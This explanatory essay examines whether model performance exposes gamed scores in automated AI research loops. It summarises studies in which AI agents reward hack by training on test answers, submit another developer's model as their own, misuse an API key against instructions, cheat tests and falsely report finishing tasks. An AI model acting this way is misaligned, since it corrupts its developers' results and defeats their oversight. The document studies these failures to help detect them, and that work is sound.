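# Trained-model capability as a target for automated AI research, and how far it resists gaming

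## How an automated research loop scores its own work

In an automated research loop, AI agents do machine-learning research by proposing a change to how a model trains, testing it, and keeping or dropping it based on a score. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a small loop called autoresearch and left its agent running for two days on the training code of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster.

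Someone then has to decide whether to believe the result, because the agent picked those 20 changes out of 700 for their scores in short runs of a small model. Karpathy checked them by applying all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which then trained 11 percent faster. A company that wanted the changes in its next product would need to know more, such as whether the gain survives at full size and whether any user would notice it.

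Such a company wants capability, meaning what a trained model can do on the tasks people want done, including tasks that no test covers. Nobody can measure that both quickly and directly, so a loop uses a proxy, which is a quantity researchers measure when measuring what they want would take too long or cost too much. Some writers hold that capabilities research has an unusually sound proxy, the performance of the models it trains, and that developers therefore soon notice when a loop has gamed its score.

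### One turn of the loop

In autoresearch, the agent edits the training script, trains the model for five minutes, and checks one number, the model's prediction error on text outside the training data. It keeps the edit if the error fell and otherwise reverts it. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a walk-through of the code, estimates about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the fixed time limit also limits how much time a bad idea can waste.

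Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University ran a larger version in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. They gave each agent a speciality, such as the model's architecture or its data, and access to a shared record of every earlier trial. An agent reads the record, writes down a hypothesis, edits the code and submits it. A separate program, which the agents may not edit, measures the run and adds the score, the running time and the reason for any failure to the record. People set up and launched the system, but did not choose proposals or repair trials after that. Of 1,197 trials on three tasks, the loop kept 45. Another 592 ran properly but did not help, and the rest crashed or broke a limit on time, size or accuracy.

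The loop uses the score to choose which changes to keep, and the agents use it to choose what to try next. One of the tasks was Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best small language model in ten minutes on eight GPUs. The agents found 16 improvements in 200 trials when they could read the shared record, but only 3 when they could see little more than the current best score. If an error in the score leads the loop to keep a useless change, later proposals build on that change.

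Over its full 900 trials on Parameter Golf, the loop reduced the model's loss from 1.0810 to 1.0722, or 0.81 percent. Judging whether that is a large improvement requires knowing what loss measures.

### Loss and the two stages of training

Language models learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this stage as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and treats most other methods as ways to harness the intelligence that results. Loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts:

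$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to that token based on all the tokens before it. The term $-\ln p$ is the surprise at a single token. It is zero when the model assigned the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Loss is therefore the average surprise per token, which *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) calls average surprisal. It is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

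Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "really" a probability of 0.5 after "I", then gives "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.125, the three surprises are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. Since $e^{1.39}$ is about 4, the model was on average as unsure as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. A change to training that raised the probability of "chocolate" to 0.25 would lower the loss to 1.16.

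Parameter Golf and autoresearch use a variant, bits per byte. With base-2 logarithms, the same surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits, for a total of 6. The three words and their spaces take up 22 bytes, so the result is 0.27 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens matters because models that split text into tokens differently get different losses per token on the same text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, raises this as one of its objections to comparing companies by loss.

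The model has to be tested on text it did not train on, since it could otherwise do well from memory. Researchers call the result held-out loss.

In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and often by reinforcement learning, so that it follows instructions and carries out tasks. They score the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as school arithmetic problems or short Python functions to complete, with a rule for marking the answers. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report that four small models averaged 7.5 percent on seven benchmarks straight after pretraining, while the versions their makers had post-trained averaged 51.1 percent. Part of that gap is only a matter of format, because a model fresh from pretraining often fails to answer in the form the marking rule requires.

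A base model's loss cannot reflect any of this, because developers measure it before post-training starts. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much the loss leaves out. He
 studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Among models with equal base-model loss, the index still rose over time, about half as fast as it did for the best such models overall.

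### From a five-minute run to revenue

A developer can choose among five measures to check whether a change helped. The table lists them from least to most expensive.

| Measure | Wait for one reading | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a small run | Minutes to hours | Loss in a full run with the same change |
| Loss in a full run | Weeks to months | What the model will be able to do after post-training |
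| Benchmark scores after post-training | Hours for a small model; for a large one, weeks more on top of the full run | Performance on the tasks people bring to the model |
| Real work | Days to months, with skilled people to judge the result | The model's worth to those who use it |
| Revenue | Months after release | The model's worth to everyone who might pay for it |

Every measure in the table is a proxy. Even revenue is one, because sales also depend on price, competitors and contracts that customers signed before the model existed.

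The differences in cost are large enough to determine where a loop can work. Rank and colleagues put the rent of one H100, a common training GPU, at $2.50 to $3 an hour. At that price, the training in a Parameter Golf trial costs about $4, and all 900 trials cost about $3,600 at most. One attempt in PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours on a single H100 to post-train a small model for one benchmark, costs up to $30 in GPU time, plus the agent's fees. Full runs produce results far more slowly. Autoresearch completes 13 runs in a little over an hour, while the 13 base models since GPT-3.5 whose held-out loss OpenAI has published span about four years (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

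So a loop searches with the measure that takes the fewest resources to run, and its developers occasionally check what it found with more demanding ones. Either kind of measure can give noisy results. When Rank and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-5.2 the same post-training assignments three times, its average on a function-calling test was 52.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 40.8. That spread reflects variation in the agent's choices as well as in the scoring, but anyone who saw only one attempt would still have learned very little.

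### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's rewording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score. Extreme selection can lead to conditions where the score and the goal are no longer correlated. Intervening on the score can break its link to the goal, and an agent with its own goals can exploit others' reliance on the score.

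Noise alone can inflate a loop's best score. Suppose a loop tries 100 ideas and measures each one once. The true gains are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The measurement error is independent of the gains and also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. Each measured score is the gain plus the error, so the scores have a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. The highest of 100 normal draws is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 2.8 points. Real gains account for 0.25/1.25, or a fifth, of the variance, so on average only a fifth of the winning score, about 0.56 points, is real gain, and the rest is measurement error.

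Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply the same arithmetic to loops that keep whatever scores better. The winner in the example is still worth keeping because the average idea is assumed to have no effect, but that assumption is generous. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and found that after the first rewrite most proposals did harm. If the 100 ideas lowered performance by a point on average, the winner would score about 1.8 but its true effect would be about −0.44, so the loop would record an improvement while the model got worse.

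How much a second measurement helps depends on where the error comes from. If the error varies randomly from run to run, as it does when it comes from the order of the training data, a repeat run of the winner will score around 0.56 on average and will reach 2.8 again only about one time in fifty. One repeat is enough to cast doubt on the 2.8, but estimating the 0.56 precisely would take many. Running every idea four times from the start would halve the error and raise the winner's expected real gain to about 0.89, but it would take four times the compute. The developer could instead estimate the real gain by multiplying the winning score by a fifth. Because this kind of correction is possible, *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes noise as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. Outsiders are often less able to make these checks. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research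 Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83 percent had released code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

Now suppose the error is built into the test. For example, the winning change might have accidentally added training data that contains the test answers, and most of the 2.8 might come from that. Repeat runs would share this error and give about 2.8 again, so averaging ten of them would make a false result look precise and well established. The score would fall only on a test without those answers.

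A short test can produce shared error even without a leak if the loop uses it repeatedly. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a program that improves a model's written instructions by trial and error, using 16 questions to choose the best version. On a task of sorting questions by type, the score on those 16 rose by 38.8 points, while accuracy on 600 other questions rose by 19.2. On a task of sorting bank customers' requests, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. Scoring the winner again on the same 16 questions would have repeated most of the overstatement, because the luck came from which questions were in the test.

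Errors of this kind can also be much larger than the bell curve in the 100-ideas example allows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of harder selection depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, the link between score and goal among the top candidates weakens extremely slowly, so harder selection still helps a little. When huge errors are common enough, the link can turn negative, and harder selection does harm. A leak or a bug in the scoring looks more like the second case, because the errors it causes are rare but very large. An idea with a false gain of 10 points, for example, will almost certainly win. If one idea in 200 produces such a gain, a loop that tries 100 ideas has a 39 percent chance of trying at least one of them, and a loop that tries 700, as Karpathy's did, has a 97 percent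 chance.

A check on a reported gain is more useful the more its errors differ from those of the score that picked the winner. In one simple check, Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the overstatement on average, and the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still about the size of a typical gain.

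## The argument that model performance corrects its own gaming

Hu and Tang could check their loops because they had set 64 questions aside. Several writers hold that capabilities research, which aims to make models able to do more, gets similar checks with almost no extra effort. A change to training has to affect a trained model, the model has to do tasks, and customers have to pay for it, so a gain that exists only in the score should be discovered at one of these steps. Most of these writers make the argument only in passing, because they are writing mainly about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. They worry that AI agents will speed up capabilities research first, since people can judge its results more easily.

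### Research that has a number to raise

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. Evaluation matters for automation because developers who can reliably judge an AI system's work can train it directly on those judgements, or try different set-ups and keep the ones that do better.

In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research, people judge results by whether a precise, quantitative measure improved. His main example is cross-entropy loss on internet text, and autoresearch tries to lower a version of it. He thinks capabilities research includes a great deal of this kind of work. In normal science, such as biology or physics, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. No single number settles those questions, but new experiments keep narrowing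 the answers, as proofs do in mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the far future, people can only think and argue, because they have no experiments or proofs to use when they need the answer. Carlsmith considers humanity's record fairly strong in normal science and much weaker in conceptual research.

Carlsmith classifies work by how it can be checked, regardless of the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Alignment research also has some metrics that developers can measure and try to improve, such as how often a model flatters its users or cheats on a test.

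*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* argues that researchers who design model architectures or reinforcement learning algorithms know what they are trying to do and how to tell if it is working, while alignment researchers often know neither. In architecture design, the test is whether perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) falls.

Carlsmith also expects that if AI agents cheat or flatter their way through capabilities research, the result will be bugs, delays and wasted effort: "The training run fails; you pick yourself up; you try again." But if they do the same in research meant to show that a powerful system is safe, the developer may not get another attempt. His description of training runs assumes that the developer can see the failure. If an automated research loop added test answers to its training data, the model would get an excellent score and nobody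 would know that the run had failed.

### Outer loops and safe failures

In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that a false gain would eventually have to show up in the "outermost feedback loop", where people can judge capabilities by fairly easy and objective measures, such as revenue from AI and, later, the world's production of chips and electricity. Dai wrote that people can judge alignment only by human opinion, which may be wrong. He added that developers can always recover from a failure in capabilities research, and concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however much effort goes into automating alignment research. Carlsmith replied that he thought this very possible.

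The loops in Dai's picture are nested. Autoresearch's loop takes five minutes and ends with a new measurement of the loss. A full training run, a round of benchmarks and a product release each take longer and test the combined result of the loops inside them. If a loop had chosen changes that improved only its own score, the company would release a model no better than the last one, customers would have no new reason to pay, and the company would have cause to look for the fault. Measuring the output of chips and electricity extends the idea to an economy in which AI systems do much of the work, presumably because people can still count physical output when prices have become hard to interpret.

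A wider loop, however, combines the effects of more changes into one result. Suppose a company puts 20 changes into its next model, and five of them only raised the score in small runs. The other 15 could still improve the model and increase sales, so the company would learn nothing about the five. Revenue is a good way to detect a loop whose gains are all false, but it is much less reliable when most of the gains are real.

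In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin (2026) explains why developers can tolerate failures in capabilities research. More direct tests are often less safe. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct way to test whether it works, but it may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish harms nobody, but the result may not carry over to people.

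Griffin then considers three ways to train an AI system to be economically productive. A developer could reward it for increasing the value of a virtual trading wallet, a real trading wallet, or a whole company by any legal means. Each target is more direct than the one before and carries more financial and legal risk, but the risk may grow gradually, and Griffin thinks an irresponsible company could get several rounds of feedback even from the third target. Such feedback can also help evaluate work that is hard to judge in isolation, such as research ideas. In capabilities research, Griffin writes, an idea "eventually cashes out in improved performance on benchmarks".

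Alignment research may lack such a ladder of tests. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person), watch the catastrophe and then adjust its training. Griffin calls tasks like this "unsafe to verify". A developer could safely reward research that looks good to human reviewers instead, but Griffin doubts that this is wise. The note claims only that the feedback in automated capabilities research does little harm itself. It does not claim that automating this research is safe overall, since the result may be a misaligned system.

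The trading examples also bear on gaming, although that is not Griffin's subject. A simulated market might fill orders of any size at the listed price. An agent that exploited this would make money in the simulation but lose money in real trading, so the more direct test would expose the exploit. But a company's valuation depends on what investors believe, and an agent could raise it by persuading them. Even a more direct target can therefore reward something other than the ability its developers wanted.

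In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Griffin's institute colleagues Bowkis, Buhl and others (2026) use the idea of "fuzzy tasks" to explain the contrast with alignment. They call a task crisp if experts agree on what counts as success, as they do for a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if experts lack clear criteria. People can supervise some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but they make systematic errors on others. Capabilities researchers can generally measure the properties they aim for, so they train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers cannot safely observe whether a powerful model would do harm once deployed, so they have to judge how much honesty tests or experiments on weaker models reveal about it. In most sciences, later work corrects researchers' misjudgements. Physicists believed for decades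 that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and then relativity made them abandon it. A developer who wrongly judged a dangerous system safe might discover the mistake only after deploying it.

### Easy to score and hard to fake

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation will favour capabilities research because its gains are easier to score and verify. These gains also suit a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Lermen's example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real software problems and tests check whether the fixes work. The strongest publicly reported model scored about 20 percent when the benchmark appeared in 2024, and by early 2026 several models scored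 above 85 percent.

Lermen also lists "the inability of a model to fake high performance" among the reasons why capabilities are efficient to train. In one sense this is right, because a model cannot pretend to solve an equation that is beyond it. If the problem is new to the model and the marking is sound, a correct answer is good evidence of ability. By contrast, a model that recognises a test of its conduct can behave well until the test is over, and Lermen cites a finding by the safety lab Apollo Research that a version of Claude mentioned being evaluated in up to 33 percent of cases.

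Model performance can still be gamed. A model that saw the answers in training can repeat them, and an agent with access to the grading program may be able to change it. An automated research loop can also report false gains without any gaming. In Hu and Tang's task of sorting bank customers' requests, a program could check every answer against the correct category, but the loop still overstated its gain because it kept whatever scored best on a short test.

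Even if capability is easier to score than alignment, it does not follow that measures of capability resist gaming when an automated research loop optimizes against them. The debate has mostly concerned how the two fields compare. When a commenter objected that heavy reinforcement learning soon leads a system to game its reward, Carlsmith answered that such general pessimism was not enough, because he was looking for reasons why alignment would be harder than capabilities research. A weakness that affects both fields equally makes no difference to his question, but it matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to trust a reported gain.

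Easy scoring can even make gaming more likely, because a loop can try more ideas when each takes less time to score. In the earlier example, one idea in 200 produces a large false gain, so a loop that tries 100 ideas has a 39 percent chance of finding at least one such idea. Now suppose human reviewers judge alignment proposals, and one proposal in 20 misleads them just as badly. If they have time to read only ten proposals, their chance of meeting at least one misleading proposal is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40 percent. The automatic score is ten times less likely than the reviewers to be badly wrong about any single idea, but the two processes are about equally likely to include a false winner.

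### Three premises

For model performance to correct its own gaming, three things have to be true:

1. The target lies close to what people want. Changes that raise the measured performance of trained models usually raise what those models can do for the people who use them.
2. Gaming the target leaves a visible failure. When a loop raises its score by another route, the gain shrinks or disappears at some later check that the developer really does make.
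3. The failure leads to a correction at a bearable cost. The developer finds the source of the false gain, repairs the score or removes the change, and loses no more time and money than it can afford.

The arguments above support these premises unevenly. Dai's outermost loop is mainly a reason to expect that failures will be visible. Griffin's safe feedback and Carlsmith's remark about trying again are reasons to expect that failures will be bearable. Carlsmith's "number go up" category contributes less than it seems to, because it establishes that a measure is precise, and a precise measure can still be far from measuring what anyone wants. For example, someone could count the words in a model's answers without error and learn almost nothing about how useful the answers are.

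A developer can tolerate a rather loose target if failures show up early and are easy to fix. But even a visible failure may be hard to trace. Suppose a full training run with 20 new changes produces a disappointing model because of one bad change. Finding it by testing half of the remaining suspects at a time could take five more full runs, each lasting weeks or months, even if every run gave a clear answer. Small runs would take far less compute, but the bad change had already looked good in small runs.

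### Doubts from inside the debate

The people who developed this argument also gave several reasons to doubt it. Carlsmith writes that capabilities research involves more than iterating blindly until a number rises. He thinks it resembles normal science in that researchers need creativity and taste, and have to interpret data, form hypotheses and decide which experiments deserve the compute. Deciding what a higher score means is part of that work, and a loop rewarded only for lowering loss gets no feedback on whether loss was the right target.

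*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* makes the same point. It grants that feedback in machine learning may be quicker than in most fields, and that researchers can fairly easily try a method on many benchmarks, but it argues that the important question about any chart is "which line went up". Researchers can train on the test set, accidentally or deliberately, fit their method too closely to one dataset, or choose a benchmark that makes the method look better than it is. The essay's examples are ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree with users, and the performance of Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. These cases weaken the claim that the target is close to what people want, because a model can win approval without being more useful. They also support the claim that failures are visible, since people outside the companies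 noticed both.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, distinguished the parts of capabilities research that have a good measure from the parts that do not. He was commenting on a forecast of the order in which AI would speed up different areas of research. He said that all capabilities work tries to get more capability for a given cost, so measuring capability usually helps. He made an exception for efficiency work that leaves the model unchanged. If a new routine performs the same calculation faster, the developer only needs to confirm that the results match and compare the costs. He also accepted perplexity as a good proxy for improvements in pretraining.

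Shah expected trouble almost everywhere else. When an AI system already does well at most tasks that take a week, the obvious way to test whether a change improved it is to give it difficult tasks, but useful results then take a very long time to arrive. The developer can try to speed up the test or look for a quicker proxy. If each reading took a week, a loop would complete 52 turns in a year, which autoresearch does in less than four and a half hours. Running many tests in parallel would let the loop try more ideas in each turn, but its agents would still wait a week to learn from the results. The problem Shah describes gets worse as models improve, because tests short enough for a loop then reveal less about the longest work the models can do.

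These premises are in tension because testing on realistic work keeps the target close to what people want but makes mistakes slow to find and correct, while a quicker proxy leaves more room between the score and the goal. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* describes the same problem in frontier training, where waiting for the next big model to show whether an idea worked would take too long, so the loop has to optimise something easier to check. Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expecting that an AI that improves itself against benchmarks in isolation will mainly get better at benchmarks.

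Carlsmith finds some comfort in these difficulties because, if poor evaluation slows capabilities research, companies will have a strong commercial reason to improve evaluation, and their methods may then help alignment research too. That is a good reason to expect companies to work on the problem, but they can have this incentive without knowing which of their measures are wrong.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave an example from biology of how hard it can be to find an error. The commenter had found two very different figures, roughly 1 millisecond and 10 milliseconds, for how long certain signalling chemicals take to be reabsorbed after nerve cells release them. Repeating the two experiments would confirm both figures. The commenter argued that one figure rested on an unstated and incorrect assumption about what it measured. Carlsmith restated the idea in his reply, saying that the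 chemical might clear the gap between cells sooner than the cells reabsorb it. He agreed that spotting this takes conceptual thinking, but said scientists can test the explanation once someone proposes it. The commenter answered that a person can usually check a flaw that an AI system points out, but cannot check its assurance that nothing is missing.

A developer with a misleading score is in the same position as those biologists. Repeating the run gives the same score, so someone has to suspect that the score measures the wrong thing before anyone can find the error. Dai's outermost loop may prompt that suspicion, but only after the company has trained and sold a model.

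Reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the intended task, gives developers a more immediate reason to be suspicious. Carlsmith noted in 2025 that models were already doing it on the kind of coding tasks that are central to capabilities research. Bowkis and colleagues cite newer figures from the companies' own documents. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such tasks in 29 percent of samples. These rates do not carry over to ordinary research, because cheating was the only way to pass, but they do show that models will sometimes cheat on a clear-cut, automatic test in that situation.

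In a comment on *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, someone who had built several optimising systems, and had earlier helped the evaluation group METR set up its tests, reported that almost every system ended up breaking or cheating its score function. Each seemed to work on the first day, but the builder then kept finding and patching faults, and after about a month found nothing more to correct. The builder was struck by how long the systems' tricks had gone undetected, and allowed that some might still be succeeding. This is one person's experience, but it illustrates both halves of the argument about visible failure. Many of the faults came to light with tolerable consequences, but the patching stopped when the builder could find no more, and some may have remained.

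*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports how often cheating was suspected in a larger experiment, in which AI agents post-trained another model to correct known alignment failures. The paper predicts that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain", but its agents did have scores to raise, and some tried to cheat. A monitor later examined 1,601 records of the agents' work and flagged 39 (2.4 percent) as possible cheating. None of the confirmed attempts became a reported method. The monitor checked how the agents had obtained their scores, whereas waiting for performance to fall might have revealed cheating much more slowly. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and the paper proposes training the agents so that their reasoning shows more faithfully what they are doing.

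## Checking that the score was earned by better training

A loop that post-trains a model produces a set of weights and a score. A developer first has to check whether the score came from better training, because an agent can also score highly with a model that has memorised the test or one that somebody else trained. Rank and colleagues found both in PostTrainBench, whose task resembles work that AI companies want to automate.

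### Ten hours on one GPU

PostTrainBench gives each agent a base model, a target benchmark, ten hours on an H100 and internet access, but no starter code or training data. The four base models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The seven benchmarks cover competition mathematics, school arithmetic, science, Python, function calling, creative writing and health advice. The agent may run the evaluation script while it works, but it may not train on the test questions, alter the script or start from any other model.

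Claude Opus 4.6 did best, raising the weighted average from 7.5 to 23.2 percent, still less than half the score of the official post-trained versions. That gain overstates how much the models learned. The same base models average 18.1 percent without training if the prompt includes a few worked examples. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Opus 4.6 raised the average from 8.5 to 25.5 percent, but random guessing would score 25 percent. Under the benchmark's weights, that rise makes up about a quarter of the agent's total gain.

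Another third comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where a model reads a request and a function's description and must write the call with exactly the right arguments. Opus 4.6 raised the average score from 1.5 to 75.9 percent. On Google's Gemma-3-4B base model, an agent built on GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 89 percent, while Google's own post-trained version scores 67 percent. Rank and colleagues point out that Google wanted a model for general use, whereas the agent only had to prepare its model for one test.

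The most instructive case of cheating also occurred on BFCL. The public copy of its data includes a subset labelled "train" that contains the evaluation questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max made 12 ten-hour runs on this benchmark, three for each base model, and used the subset with three of the four models. The GPT agents had written in their notes that they should avoid test contamination, and Rank and colleagues say this one failed to recognise what the subset contained. A hurried human researcher might have made the same mistake, but the resulting scores are worthless whether or not the agent understood what it was doing.

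The 89 percent came from the same agent on the same benchmark. The organisers give any run they catch cheating the base model's score, so the 89 percent presumably came from a run they did not flag. The agent's BFCL average, 30.8 percent with a standard deviation of 50.8, is consistent with a mix of very high scores and scores reset to almost zero. Retraining the model without the mislabelled subset would show whether the 89 percent was genuine.

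To catch cheating, the organisers had an AI agent built on GPT-5.1 Codex read the code from each run. When they extended the benchmark to more agents, this agent raised 23 flags for contamination across five of them. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied individual BFCL questions and their answers into its training data. It also used a public dataset containing problems derived from the Python benchmark HumanEval, a leak that an honest agent could easily miss. Kimi K2.5 read the marking criteria for the health questions and wrote training examples to match.

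Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of the flags, in 84 runs. Since it was also the best performer, Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding things to exploit. Their results only weakly support that idea, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags.

Two agents broke the rules in ways that did not involve test data. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official post-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B as its own work. It recorded the substitution in a note in its script. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had an OpenAI API key for running the evaluation, and the instructions forbade any other use. About two and a half hours into a creative-writing run, it noted the restriction. Around hour seven, after its models had repeatedly produced garbled text, it used the key to have another OpenAI model write training examples.

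In a later test, a model that had memorised GPQA would do badly on new science questions, which would expose its false gain. The official Qwen model would do well on new questions because it is better than the base model, and the developer would credit a training recipe that had produced only garbage. The third model may have learned something useful from the forbidden training examples, in which case its gain would last and the only fault would be that the agent had used a resource it was told to leave alone. So the argument that model performance exposes gaming works for memorised answers, but someone has to look at how the model was produced to discover the other two cases.

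### Shortcuts planted on purpose

PostTrainBench could count only the cheating that its auditing agent recognised. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew what a false gain would look like. They gave agents three prediction tasks on tables of invented data. The agents worked in a loop like autoresearch's, scoring each change to a program on a public test set. The researchers then scored the final program on a hidden set without the shortcut.

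In the first task, many rows come from the same source, or entity, such as one person or one device. The number to predict is

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is a row's 50 features, $\beta$ is a set of weights that a model can learn, and $b_e$ is an offset peculiar to entity $e$. Suppose each row records a household's electricity use and the features describe the weather. Some households use more than the weather would predict, and nothing in the weather reveals which ones. The public test contains the same households as the training data, so an agent can look up how much each of them used before and predict its use very accurately. The hidden test has new households, for which the lookup is useless.

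In the second task, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with the same answer, so copying those answers scores higher than modelling the data. In the third, the labels are random, with even odds, so no honest method can beat 50 percent except by luck. The right response is to report that there is nothing to learn.

Each of seven agents worked through 180 versions of these tasks. Half the versions included an extra rule warning against leaks, duplicates and overlapping entities. AI judges then decided whether each submitted program relied on a shortcut.

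| Agent | Shortcut taken, all runs (%) | Without the extra rule (%) | With the extra rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3 | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All agents | 57.1 | 60.2 | 54.0 |

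Kimi K2.5's overall shortcut rate makes it look better than it was, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that did, the rate was 46.8 percent. The extra rule made a large difference only for GPT-5.4. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to record whether each experiment was valid when logging it, but this made almost no difference. The shortcut rate was 55.6 percent without this step and 56.3 percent with it.

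The task affected how often agents took the shortcut more than the warning did. Agents took it in 82.5 percent of runs with overlapping entities and 72.5 percent with near-copies, but in only 16.3 percent when the labels were random. They also took shortcuts more often with the smallest tables, which had 100 rows, than with the largest, which had 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a legitimate pattern is easier to find in more data. With overlapping entities, however, more data did not make shortcuts less common, and they think this is because the shortcut was still the easiest way to get a high score.

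These figures do not measure dishonesty, because the judges counted a program whose gain failed on the hidden test even if ordinary optimisation had led to it. The sample log in the agents' instructions lists predicting each group's average as an experiment an agent might try, which is very close to the household lookup. A statistician told only to reduce the error on this test might well have used that lookup. This may explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro was never flagged in PostTrainBench, where the rules named the forbidden acts, but took the shortcut in 62.2 percent of runs here.

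In the runs that both judges counted as reward hacking, however, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually described the shortcut as a successful strategy and questioned its validity in only 1.1 percent of such runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7 percent but still submitted the program.

The hidden test exposed the false gains without anyone having to decide what an agent knew. On the two tasks with numbers to predict, the typical program that relied on a shortcut had an error 1.005 higher on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with a difference of 0.012 for the other programs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this contrast cannot confirm that they judged well, but a developer could use the gap directly to detect false gains. The gap appeared because the researchers chose new households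 for the hidden test. If they had held back random rows from the old households instead, the lookup would have worked on those rows too, and the false gain would also have appeared in the hidden score.

BaitBench uses small invented tables, but it also reports quite different behaviour when agents trained language models. Tests of autoresearch with five agents found no cheating, even when the targets were impossible or the agent was told that a funding demonstration depended on strong results. The paper credits strict procedure and clear instructions. The design of autoresearch probably helps too, because every score comes from a new training run that starts from random weights, so an agent has no finished model to swap in. This result supports the idea that pretraining loss is hard to game, but it comes from a few preliminary runs.

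The results for post-training were less reassuring. Prasad and colleagues removed the four rules in PostTrainBench that forbid particular kinds of cheating, and agents then cheated in four of five runs on HumanEval. In one of those four, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 99.4 percent after two hours, which should make anyone suspicious. But two of the other cheating runs scored 70.1 and 75.6 percent, close to the 71.5 percent that the four official post-trained models average on HumanEval, so those scores would not have warned a developer.

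### When the write-up is better than the result

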